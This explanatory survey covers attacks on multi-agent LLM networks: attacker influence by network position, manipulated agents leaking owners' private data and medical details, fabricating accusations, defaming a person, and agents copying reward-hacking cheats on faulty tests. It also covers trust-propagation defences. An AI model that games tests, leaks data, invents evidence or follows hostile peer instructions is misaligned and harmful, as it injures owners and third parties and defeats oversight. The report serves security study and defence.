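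For larger networks, *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) gives the solution for all agents at once:

B* = (I − H)⁻¹ΓS

Here B* lists the final opinions and S the first opinions. Γ is a table with the agents' γ values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the same but with ones on the diagonal. H, which here is a table and not the hub, holds the weights each agent gives to its own and other agents' current opinions. Every final opinion is a weighted average of first opinions, so an attacker's influence is the share of the weight that falls on its first opinion.

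### When one agent dominates

If no honest agent has any attachment to its first opinion, a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually converts every agent it can reach, directly or through others. It doesn't need a good reputation or a central position, although both speed up the process. This version of the model, with every γ at 0, is the DeGroot model.

A hub has great influence in the DeGroot model even when it is honest. In a star network, every other agent (a leaf) communicates only with the hub. If all agents have the same α, the hub's first opinion carries half the weight in the final consensus, regardless of the number of leaves. An honest mistake at the hub can therefore outweigh the correct opinions of most of the network.

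If honest agents keep some attachment to their first opinions, the attacker cannot take over completely, and its position in the network matters more. Abedini and colleagues say that an attacker dominates if its first opinion makes up more than half of the network's average final opinion, with the attacker's own final opinion included in that average. The conditions for dominance depend on the number of agents, N, the honest agents' peer pull, ψ, and the trust weight, w, that they give the attacker. The table applies these conditions to six agents that divide their attention equally among their contacts, so w is 0.2 for an honest agent with five contacts. The last two columns use α = 0.5.

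| Attacker's position | Condition for dominating | Needed with six agents | Attacker's share, γ = 0.2 | Attacker's share, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | ψ > (N − 2) / (2(N − 1)) | ψ > 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Fully connected network | w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ) / (Nψ) | ψ > 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Leaf of a star | w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²) / (2ψ + (N − 2)ψ²) | ψ > 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An attacker at the hub is strongest because the leaves hear nobody else. In a fully connected network, the attacker also reaches everyone directly, but each agent hears four honest agents as well. An attacker at a leaf first has to persuade the honest hub, which passes on only a weakened version of the attacker's opinion. An attacker can dominate the average opinion to a greater or lesser degree, which differs from the sudden, general collapse of trust that other models describe.

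### Three ways to resist and what they cost

The conditions suggest three protections: adding honest agents, making them more attached to their own opinions, and reducing the trust weight of the attacker.

Adding honest agents reduces the attacker's share much more in a fully connected network than in a star with the attacker at its hub. With a γ of 0.2 and an α of 0.5, going from four agents to eight lowers the share from 0.55 to 0.32 in the fully connected network. In the star, it falls only from 0.75 to 0.71, and no number of extra leaves can bring it below 0.67. Adding agents also requires more computing power. If every agent sends a message to every other in each round, four agents send 12 messages per round and eight send 56.

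An operator can make agents more stubborn by raising γ, telling them to stick to verified information, or by raising α, telling them to examine a claim critically before accepting it. This works against an attacker in any position, including a hub. But stubborn agents also resist correction. Suppose two honest agents listen only to each other, and one starts at 0 and the other at 1. With a γ of 0.2, they end at 0.4 and 0.6. With a γ of 0.5, they end further apart, at 0.25 and 0.75. A stubborn agent that is wrong also pulls the group further off course than an open-minded one would.

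Among six fully connected agents with the same γ of 0.2 and α of 0.5, cutting the attacker's trust weight from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the honest agents' final opinion from 0.29 to 0.09. This requires no extra agents and lets honest agents keep persuading one another, but someone has to identify the agent to distrust. It also has no effect in the formula for a hub attacker, because a leaf has no other contact to shift its trust to. In a star, the leaves would need another source of information or a way to give all outside opinions less weight. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* also tests a defence that adjusts trust weights according to the agents' record of correct answers.

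### Tests with language-model agents

Abedini and colleagues tested the model with six language models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Ministral 3 14B. They used 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, in which an agent has to pick the right software tool for a request. All the questions were multiple choice with five options. Each network had four, six or eight agents, including one attacker.

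Each agent first answered alone and stated a probability for every option. The agents then exchanged arguments and revised their answers for ten rounds. The attacker ran on the same language model as the others but received a randomly chosen wrong answer, with instructions to defend it as its own view and rebut any agent that disagreed.

In one ToolBench question, a user wanted to send a text message, and all five honest agents first chose the right tool, *SMS_v2*. The attacker, a leaf in a star network, argued that this obvious name was a trap and that the real messaging tool was *petFood*. The hub changed its answer in the first round, the other honest agents followed in the second, and all five still agreed on the wrong answer after the tenth.

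To measure success, the researchers took the questions that all the honest agents had answered correctly when no attacker was present. The attack success rate is the share of honest agents that started with the right answer to these questions and finished with a wrong one. The averages for networks of six agents, over both tasks and four sets of instructions to the honest agents, were:

| Language model | Attacker at the hub | Fully connected | Attacker at a leaf |
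|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |
| All six | 65% | 33% | 24% |

For every language model, the attacker's three positions ranked in the order the theory predicts. Without an attacker, between 0% and 14% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and task, so ordinary errors explain little of the hub attacker's success. The choice of language model mattered about as much as position. GPT-5 mini was hard to mislead unless the attacker was at the hub, while Ministral 3 14B was vulnerable everywhere. Larger networks generally resisted better, but size helped least against a hub attacker, again as the theory predicts.

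Some of the detailed results fit the mathematical model less well. In that model, greater openness to others always helps the attacker. But in fully connected networks, the attack worked on GPT-5 mini 2.5% of the time when the honest agents were told to be highly agreeable, and 15.5% of the time when they were told to be moderately agreeable. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern. The most agreeable agents probably sided with the honest majority, a behavior that a weighted average captures poorly.

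The honest agents' persuasiveness also affected the results when the attacker was the hub, though it should make no difference there because no honest agent hears any other. When moderately agreeable Gemini agents were told to be moderately rather than barely persuasive, attack success on CommonsenseQA fell from 94% to 56%. Telling an agent to argue for its answer seems to make it hold on to that answer as well, so an instruction that appears to change one quantity in the model can also change another.

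### How closely the model fits

The researchers fitted the update rule to the agents' stated probabilities after the discussions; the agents did not use the rule themselves. The average fit, measured by R² (where 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.85 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers fitted the rule to the discussion up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.97.

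This is a good fit for such a simple rule, but the test was fairly easy. Opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so the last three were often easy to predict. The researchers had also already observed the earlier rounds of the same discussion. Predicting the outcome of a new question from the agents' known γ and α would be harder, and more useful to an operator.

The instructions may also have improved the fit. They told highly agreeable agents to shift their belief by 70–80% when another agent gave any reasoning, and moderately agreeable agents to shift by 30–40% if the reasoning exposed a real flaw in their argument. An agent that obeys such instructions already behaves much like the formula. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) also used a special prompt in its Friedkin–Johnsen tests, telling agents they could take their initial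 beliefs into account. DeepSeek V3 agents followed both the Friedkin–Johnsen and DeGroot models closely, while Mistral Large agents fitted worst.

The *petFood* case shows a further limit. The hub heard four honest leaves and one attacker, but after a single round it put 80% on the attacker's answer. Equal weights would have left that answer well below half. The rule can reproduce the jump only if the attacker's trust weight is very high for this question, so the weight reflects both how convincing the argument was and how much the hub trusts its source. An operator therefore cannot predict the weight from reputation alone.

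Real attackers could be more dangerous than those in the tests if they ran on a stronger language model, chose the most plausible falsehood instead of a random one, or made claims that other agents cannot check. But agents doing real work may be able to test a claim by running a tool, which a multiple-choice discussion does not allow. The experiments measure changes in stated answers, so they do not show how often an agent would carry out a harmful action.

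### When agents discuss opinions instead of facts

These models did worse in tests on debatable topics. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. The researchers assigned each agent a starting opinion and told it how much weight to give its own view. The agents usually agreed in the end, but not on the opinion the DeGroot model predicted. The typical error was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the model was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

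The DeGroot model did predict how fast the agents would agree. The number of rounds needed to halve their disagreement closely matched

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, by absolute value, of the table of trust weights. It is generally smaller in better-connected networks, which therefore reach agreement sooner. The network shaped the speed of agreement, while the final opinion depended mostly on the topic. Discussions of Bitcoin drifted towards opposition even when most agents started in favour, and discussions of veganism drifted towards support.

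Adding attachment to first opinions doesn't solve this problem. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) ran discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among 30 agents, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which includes this attachment, predicted opinions no better than the DeGroot model. Adding a third influence, a pull towards one opinion shared by all agents running on the same language model, cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. In the fitted rule, this shared opinion had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37, while the agents' first opinions never had a weight above 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding the agents of them.

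The source of the agents' first opinions may explain why these results differ from the good fit in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. In that paper, the honest agents worked out their own first answers, so attachment to a first answer would look the same as a pull towards what the language model already believed. Yazici and colleagues and Probine and colleagues assigned the first opinions, which separated the two effects. If the language model's own beliefs provide most of the resistance, agents may be much easier to mislead about things their training did not cover. A compromised agent would often make claims about such things, for example that a supplier's latest update is safe.

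### Whether the shape of the network matters

The most direct challenge comes from *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026), which measured how eight small language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's. When the two agents clearly disagreed, 5% to 24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the other agent's opinion, which cannot happen if an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of the two.

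In discussions among 12 agents, changing the network's shape shifted a model's final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while switching to another language model shifted it by up to 0.82. Dhayalkar also used the measured responses to simulate networks of 10,000 agents. Four of the eight language models ended up accepting false claims without any attacker, because small shifts towards agreement accumulated over 30 rounds.

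The simulations also included stubborn agents, which always held the true opinion. Making up to 10% of the agents stubborn moved the average opinion by at most 0.15. For some language models, the main effect was to prevent agreement. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of simulations ending in consensus fell from 100% to 0%.

This is strong evidence against the DeGroot model, in which even one stubborn agent eventually brings everyone it can reach to its own view. It is weaker evidence against the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If γ is 0.2, α is 0.5 and each agent gives a tenth of its attention to stubborn agents, that model predicts that disagreement will last and that ordinary agents will move only about a sixth of the way towards the stubborn ones.

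The 12-agent discussions did not test the danger of a compromised hub either, since they included a star network but no attacker at its centre. Network shape may matter little when all agents are honest and run on the same language model, but a great deal when an attacker controls the information the others receive. The agents in Dhayalkar's measurements also received only a short statement of another agent's confidence, without the tailored arguments that persuaded the hub to choose *petFood*.

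## What has happened when trusted agents were taken over

Microsoft Research attacked a working network, an internal platform with more than 100 agents. For weeks, the agents had posted in a public forum, sent each other private messages, arranged meetings, traded goods and built reputations. Agents in the discussion tests, by contrast, argued about quiz questions and had nothing to lose by being wrong. Each agent on the platform acted for a human owner and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated it every few minutes, so it could act without waiting for instructions.

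An agent's reputation on this platform came from other agents' upvotes, downvotes and comments, and agents with low scores could not use some tools. The platform also limited agents' tool use and made them wait 30 minutes between posts. These votes differ from the records of good and bad outcomes used to calculate a beta score, because agents can upvote a false post.

### A false accusation from a reputable agent

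In one test, the attacker wanted to turn the network against an innocent agent while staying hidden, so it posted nothing itself. It manipulated a reputable agent into posting a warning in the forum that the innocent agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add made-up support.

The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. The original poster wrote 108 of them, defending an accusation that had not been its own idea, while the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. Some agents invented evidence, claiming for example that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". One agent objected that the thread was "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

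Upvotes made the post more visible, which brought in more comments, and the invented evidence in those comments made the accusation look stronger to later readers. The Friedkin–Johnsen model describes agents moving towards a claim, but not agents making up new reasons to believe it. Jøsang's warning about repeated opinions fits better, because none of the dozens of agents discussing the accusation had first-hand evidence for it.

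The attacker did not risk its reputation. The poster's owner had neither written nor approved the accusation, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker. If the other agents had found out that the accusation was false, they would have blamed the poster. The agent that objected also took a risk, because downvotes lower an agent's score and agents with low scores lose tools. A voting system like this can therefore penalize agents that are right.

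It is less clear how much the poster's reputation contributed. Microsoft Research describes the attack as borrowing a trusted agent's reputation, but it doesn't give the poster's score and didn't test the same accusation from an agent with a low one. A good score at least meant that the poster kept its full set of tools. But the forum let a single post reach the whole network, so the poster had the reach of a hub regardless of how many agents trusted it. The early votes and comments that the attacker arranged may have mattered more than the poster's reputation or reach, and the poster's 108 comments kept the thread active.

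To separate these causes, researchers would have to post the same accusation from agents with high, average and low reputations, with and without the early votes, and count how many others joined in. Without that comparison, the case shows only that an attacker can use a reputable agent this way. An unknown agent with the same early support might have done just as well.

### Attacks that did not depend on reputation

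Microsoft Research also sent one agent a message, disguised as a game, that asked it to disclose its owner's private data and pass the message on. The message reached all six agents in the test group. Each disclosed data and chose the next recipient itself. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 language model calls, at the owners' expense.

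Microsoft wrote in a later post that such messages reached more than 100 agents. The original report describes a test group of six agents on a platform of more than 100, so the larger number is probably the total on the platform.

All six agents complied, so the test can't show whether a more reputable sender would have been more successful. An agent's position in the network mattered little, because each agent could look up any other in a directory and write to it. The attack succeeded mainly because agents followed a peer's instructions. *Agent Smith* (2024), an earlier simulation, showed that a single manipulated image could spread to nearly every agent in groups of up to a million that chatted in random pairs, none of which had a reputation.

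Another attack used one agent as a go-between. The attacker gave it a made-up role as a helper to a second agent and asked it to report back. The go-between wrote its own questions, which were longer and friendlier than the attacker's request. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its owner's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. The second agent dealt only with the go-between, so it couldn't tell where the questions came from.

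Microsoft Research uses the term "invisibility" for the risk that arises because no single agent sees the whole path of a message. The attacker needed a go-between to reach the target, but that agent did not have to be a hub. Any agent willing to contact the target would have worked. In other cases, agents passed fabricated security alerts to their owners, so the alerts also reached people the attacker had never contacted.

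The attacker could also mislead agents that tried to check a claim before acting on it. It registered three new agents with official-sounding names, and all three contacted the same target about an invented audit. Each named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it, so a target that followed up with them would be asking agents the attacker controlled.

Many agents complied, although Microsoft Research does not say what share. Some refused, one of them arguing that "a chorus is not a credential." Among those that complied, one sent summaries of its private conversations with five other agents, including times and message counts. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, so the attack could also affect its later work.

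The three false auditors had no record of good work, and their authority came from their names and their agreement with one another. A reputation system could have helped in this case if the targets had looked up the auditors and treated a missing record as a reason for doubt. EigenTrust's protection against closed groups would also have limited what the three could gain by praising one another.

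### Copying a teammate's cheat

An agent can also spread harm by example, without asking others to do anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. It could submit a correct program that failed the test or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted agents that did so as cheating.

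Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats:

| Language model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
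|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated at a high rate even with no cheat in view, probably because agents were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that statement alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat, so cheating may start in a team without a compromised member. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

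The first cheater in Vaid's experiments was always an ordinary teammate without a reputation score. The experiments therefore show that misconduct can spread without any special reputation, but they didn't test whether a good reputation would make it spread faster. Some of the results suggest that the source matters little. When single agents saw a working cheat, attributing it to an accepted teammate made no difference. Adding a message in which the cheater recommended its own method made almost no difference either (53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 of 84 without it). But agents were somewhat more likely to copy a cheat presented as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84).

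Approval by the system had a much larger effect than the cheater's recommendation, but withdrawing that approval only partly reversed the effect. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The record still showed those agents working code that passed the faulty test. Lowering a compromised agent's trust score may therefore do little to stop others from copying its work while that work remains visible. Vaid suggests testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

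The effect also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Much of the influence therefore disappeared with the old conversation.

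Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each to study how cheating spreads over several hops. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters among the other 191 agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

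The planted cheater was not a hub, since only six agents could see its work. It also can't have caused most of the early cheating, because about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated early on and at most six of them could have seen the planted cheat by then. The others may have reacted to their honest neighbours' failures. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

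The contrast between 44% and 2% may also overstate the influence of neighbours. A problem that makes cheating more likely produces both more cheaters and more agents with cheating neighbours, so some of the difference may come from the problem itself. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The shape of the network seemed to matter less. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in those where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but the experiment was too small to establish that this difference was real.

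### Trust between agents in the same organisation

Agents may also trust each other simply because they belong to the same organisation. In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin drew attention to attacks that exploit this. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), describes how a harmful instruction can enter through one component and continue as an ordinary work request. The next agent receives it from a trusted internal source and may check it less strictly than a request from outside.

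*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) covers systems that use one protocol to connect agents to tools and another to let them delegate tasks. If an agent that has absorbed a harmful instruction delegates a task, the receiving agent inherits the trust placed in the first agent and can then use outside services under that agent's identity. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint on the same type of attack, adds a route in the opposite direction, in which a malicious agent impersonates another to gain access to tools.

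Syed describes a pattern of attack but gives no success rate or number of agents reached. The evidence from real systems concerns a related weakness in the servers that connect agents to tools. According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), a researcher reported the same type of flaw to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and all five fixed it. The servers sent requests to addresses supplied by an agent without properly checking where they led, so anyone who controlled the agent might reach internal systems.

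The researcher had predicted in May that unrelated teams would make this mistake, and considers the five cases confirmation that the problem is structural. The cases are good evidence that developers trust agents' requests too readily, but much weaker evidence of how often one agent passes a harmful instruction to another, because an attacker could exploit such a server through a single agent.

When agents accept every internal request, a new agent gets the same trust as one with years of good work. The most useful agent for an attacker is then one that reads outside material and can delegate to agents with more access, even if its reputation is poor. In the seven-agent example, F has no endorsements, but it would be as good an entry point as H if all seven agents accepted any internal request.

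### How agents began to resist

Some agents on the Microsoft Research platform became more careful without being specifically told to. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content, although it had only a general instruction to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post in the forum. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents adopted the same norms before encountering any attack.

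This resistance spread much as the false accusation had, through a popular post that other agents repeated. Microsoft Research considers the resistance an early sign of defence, but gives no success rates from before and after the manifesto. There was also no similar group of agents without the manifesto for comparison, so its effect is hard to separate from whatever else the agents had learned in the meantime.

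Vaid measured the effect of warnings. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 to 18 of 84. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks of 256 agents, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

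The warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents cheating despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Placement also mattered, since a note in the shared record, above the honest agent's code, had almost no effect.

The honest agents had no special reputation, so an agent can influence a network without one, whether it is warning others or cheating. This is a reason to be cautious about filtering messages by reputation. Hiding messages from agents with low scores would block some attackers, but it could also block honest warnings, especially if agents lose reputation for disagreeing with the majority.

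## How distrust spreads once a compromise is found

Once an operator discovers that a hub is compromised, other agents can simply stop relying on it. It is harder to decide what to think of the agents connected with it. Distrust can reach them by three routes:

- Agents that the hub endorsed lose its support.
- Agents that endorsed the hub lose credibility as judges of others.
- Agents that the hub rated badly may have lost trust because of slander. This can happen before anyone discovers the compromise, while the hub's word still counts.

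### When guilt by association is justified

A connection with a compromised agent is evidence against another agent only if such connections are more common among compromised agents than among sound ones. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the connection if compromised) / (chance of the connection if sound)

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of being compromised before anyone considers its connections. If a given connection is equally common among compromised and sound agents, the chance stays at 5%. The chance rises to 14% if the connection is three times as common among compromised agents, and to 57% if it is 25 times as common. These ratios are illustrative, and an operator would have to estimate the actual ratio for each kind of connection.

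The ratio also depends on when the connection arose. An endorsement that H gave A before the takeover is not evidence against A. If A acted on H's messages after the takeover, that connection is separate and more serious, because the messages may have compromised A too.

### Agents that the hub endorsed

An attacker who controls a hub chooses which agents it endorses, and those agents usually have no say. Links between web pages work much like endorsements, and search engines faced the same problem with them. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, observed that good pages seldom link to spam but spam pages often link to good ones. Some spammers link to good pages to make their own page useful enough that other sites will link to it.

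*Adversarial Web Search*, a survey of this research, explains the asymmetry by noting that people control the links on their own pages but not the links others make to them. It also describes a spam-detection program that worked best when it treated a link from a normal page to a spam page as very unlikely, and a link from a spam page to a normal page as only slightly unlikely. By analogy, an endorsement from a compromised agent is weak evidence against the agent it endorses. If operators treated it as strong evidence, an attacker could discredit honest competitors by endorsing them.

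Cancelling the hub's endorsements without adding a penalty is fairer, but it can still change scores a great deal. Suppose the operator removes H from the seven-agent example and recalculates EigenTrust with an a of 0.15 and equal starting shares. C, D, E and F trusted only H, so they now endorse nobody, and the calculation spreads their weight evenly over the six remaining agents. The middle column below rescales these six agents' old scores to add up to 1, so that they can be compared with the new ones.

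| Agent | Score with H | Share among the six, with H | Score without H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 0.137 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| D and E (each) | 0.080 | 0.135 | 0.240 |
| F | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.130 |

A, B and C used to rank above D and E but now rank below them and level with F, though none of the six changed its behaviour. A, B and C are wrongly penalised, though nobody intended this. D benefits because A now gives D all of its trust instead of half, and E benefits from B in the same way. F's score rises only because the agents that used to trust H now spread their trust evenly.

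The fall is so steep because A, B and C had no other endorser. If F had also endorsed A, A would have scored 0.200 after H's removal instead of 0.130. Even a second endorser with little reputation can therefore protect an agent.

An operator who knows when the takeover happened can cancel just the endorsements H made afterward. If H endorsed A, B and C before the takeover, the operator could stop H from working but leave those endorsements in the calculation, and all three would keep their scores. But if the estimated date is too late, any accomplices of the attacker that H endorsed between the takeover and that date keep their scores too.

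Stronger suspicion is reasonable if an agent's only endorsement came after the takeover, or if other evidence suggests that it worked with the attacker. Mutual links alone are a poor test. *Adversarial Web Search* describes a method that traces links back from known spam sites and condemns every site that can both reach one of them and be reached from it through links. In the example, this would condemn A, B, C, D and E, because they all trust H and H's trust reaches all five.

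### Agents that endorsed the hub

Agents choose whom they endorse, so a bad endorsement is stronger evidence about the agent that gave it than about the agent that received it. Two methods for finding web spam apply this principle in opposite directions.

TrustRank starts with pages that a person has checked and passes trust forward along their links. Its formula is the same as EigenTrust's, with the checked pages as the pre-trusted agents. Gyöngyi and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on 31 million websites, starting from 178 trusted sites. They divided the sites into 20 groups by rank and judged a sample of 748 sites by hand. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest group were spam when ranked by PageRank, which uses links alone. TrustRank's top five groups contained virtually no spam.

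Anti-TrustRank starts with known spam pages and passes suspicion backward to the pages that link to them. *Web Spam Detection with Anti-Trust Rank* (Krishnan and Raj, 2006) compared it with TrustRank on 18.5 million British web pages, giving Anti-TrustRank 40 known spam pages and TrustRank 40 good ones. Anti-TrustRank was more accurate at picking out spam at every list length tested. The spam it found also had an average PageRank more than six times that of the spam TrustRank found.

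Krishnan and Raj explain that each method is most reliable close to its starting pages. TrustRank can identify good pages near the trusted ones, but a low score may only mean that a page is far from them. About 13 million of the sites in the TrustRank test had no incoming links, so they scored zero whether they were good or bad. F would be in the same position in a network of agents.

The comparison probably favours Anti-TrustRank. The researchers counted a page as spam if its address contained strings such as "viagra" or "casino", and they chose the 40 spam pages from the same list. They do not mention excluding those 40 from the results, and including them could greatly affect the results for short lists.

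Anti-TrustRank, applied to the seven agents, would put all the initial suspicion on H and pass it back to the agents that trust H. If every trust score counts as a link, and suspicion that reaches F returns to H because nobody trusts F, then A and B each get a suspicion score of 0.125, and C, D, E and F each get 0.068. A and B score higher than the other four because A also endorses D and B also endorses E, and both D and E trusted H. But all six had good reason to trust H before the attack. A page that links to spam usually links to something that was already spam, whereas an agent may have endorsed a hub that was sound at the time.

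An endorser deserves to lose credibility if the hub was already compromised and the endorser should have noticed, or if it kept endorsing the hub after a clear warning. Repeated mistakes of this kind are better evidence than a single one. An operator could use the beta formula to score an agent's endorsements separately, counting an endorsement as bad only if the endorsed agent was already compromised when the endorser gave or renewed it.

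Gyöngyi and colleagues suggest another clue, the number of endorsements an agent gives. They argue that people who link to hundreds of pages usually choose them less carefully than people who link to a few, so TrustRank divides a page's trust among its links. One bad endorsement out of hundreds may therefore show only that the agent endorses too freely.

An endorser that judges other agents poorly can still do good work, so this penalty should not lower the trust score for its own tasks. However, penalties for endorsers make agents reluctant to endorse newcomers, and they give an endorser that discovers a compromise a reason to keep quiet about it. An operator could reduce this second problem by waiving the penalty for endorsers that report a compromise themselves.

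### Slander by a trusted agent

A compromised hub can also damage other agents before anyone catches it, and in EigenTrust it can do so just by withdrawing its trust. If H stops endorsing C and divides its trust between A and B, C's score drops from 0.137 to 0.021, the same as F's, while H's own score only falls from 0.408 to 0.386. Accusing C would have no further effect, because EigenTrust counts a negative rating as zero. This protects agents with other supporters, since H cannot cancel the trust those supporters give. A slanderer can do more harm in a system that accepts negative ratings.

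Honest criticism may also be too rare to balance the slander. According to *Adversarial Web Search*, people in many online communities avoid giving negative ratings because they fear retaliation or further unpleasantness. If most agents withhold criticism, a few false accusations can make up a large share of the negative ratings.

An attacker can also get someone else's agent to spread the slander. In a test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher impersonated an agent's owner, invented an emergency, and told the agent to spread defamatory claims about a person. The agent emailed the claims to its entire mailing list and others, and tried to post them on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The target was a human, but the same method could work against an agent. The test shows how easily slander can start, but it did not measure how many recipients believed the claims.

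Language-model agents can sometimes recognise slander. In an experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents decided whether to cooperate based partly on public gossip. Two attackers always refused to cooperate, praised each other and falsely criticised honest agents. With most of the language models tested, the honest agents still did better than the attackers. The more capable agents compared reports, discounted the false criticism and cooperated less with the attackers.

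However, these attackers had visibly bad records, which gave the others good reason to doubt them. A compromised hub could keep doing good work while it slandered its rivals, and the experiment doesn't show whether other agents would detect this. Agents can protect themselves by giving weight to their own dealings with the accused. Pavlovic recommends combining public recommendations with private scores because private scores are harder for an attacker to corrupt. This helps only agents that have dealt with the accused before.

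After the hub is exposed, an operator should cancel the negative ratings it gave during the compromise. The operator should not count those ratings in favour of the agents the hub criticised, because an attacker could then protect an accomplice by criticising it in advance. Cancelling the ratings may not undo all the damage. An agent that lost work because of slander has had fewer chances to build its record, and other agents may have repeated the criticism as if it were their own. The system can remove those copies only if it recorded where each opinion came from.

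### How far distrust should pass

If distrust of H lowers an agent's trust in A, should it also lower the agent's trust in D, which A endorsed? *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) compared several answers using data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and could mark other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. Epinions paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, so many tried to cheat. Partly in response, the site added the distrust option about six months after its launch.

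The method stores trust in a matrix, T, and distrust in another, D. The entry in row i and column j of T is how much user i trusts user j, from 0 to 1, and the same entry in D is how much i distrusts j. If both entries are zero, i has no opinion of j. With a single scale from 0 to 1, a zero could mean either distrust or no opinion.

The calculation uses a matrix of beliefs, B, which is either T alone or T − D. A judgement can pass from one user to another in four ways, shown here with the seven agents:

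| Way | Example | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation | F trusts H and H trusts A, so F should trust A. | B |
| Co-citation | A trusts both H and D. F also trusts H, so F should trust D. | BᵀB |
| Transpose trust | F trusts H, so H should trust F to some degree. | Bᵀ |
| Trust coupling | C and F both trust H. H trusts C, so H should also trust F. | BBᵀ |

Here Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. The four ways are combined with weights that set how much each one counts:

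C = 0.4B + 0.4BᵀB + 0.1Bᵀ + 0.1BBᵀ

Multiplying C by itself k times, written Cᵏ, passes judgements along k steps. Guha and colleagues then treat distrust in one of three ways:

- **Ignore it:** B = T, and the result is Cᵏ.
- **Pass it one step:** B = T, and the result is Cᵏ(T − D).
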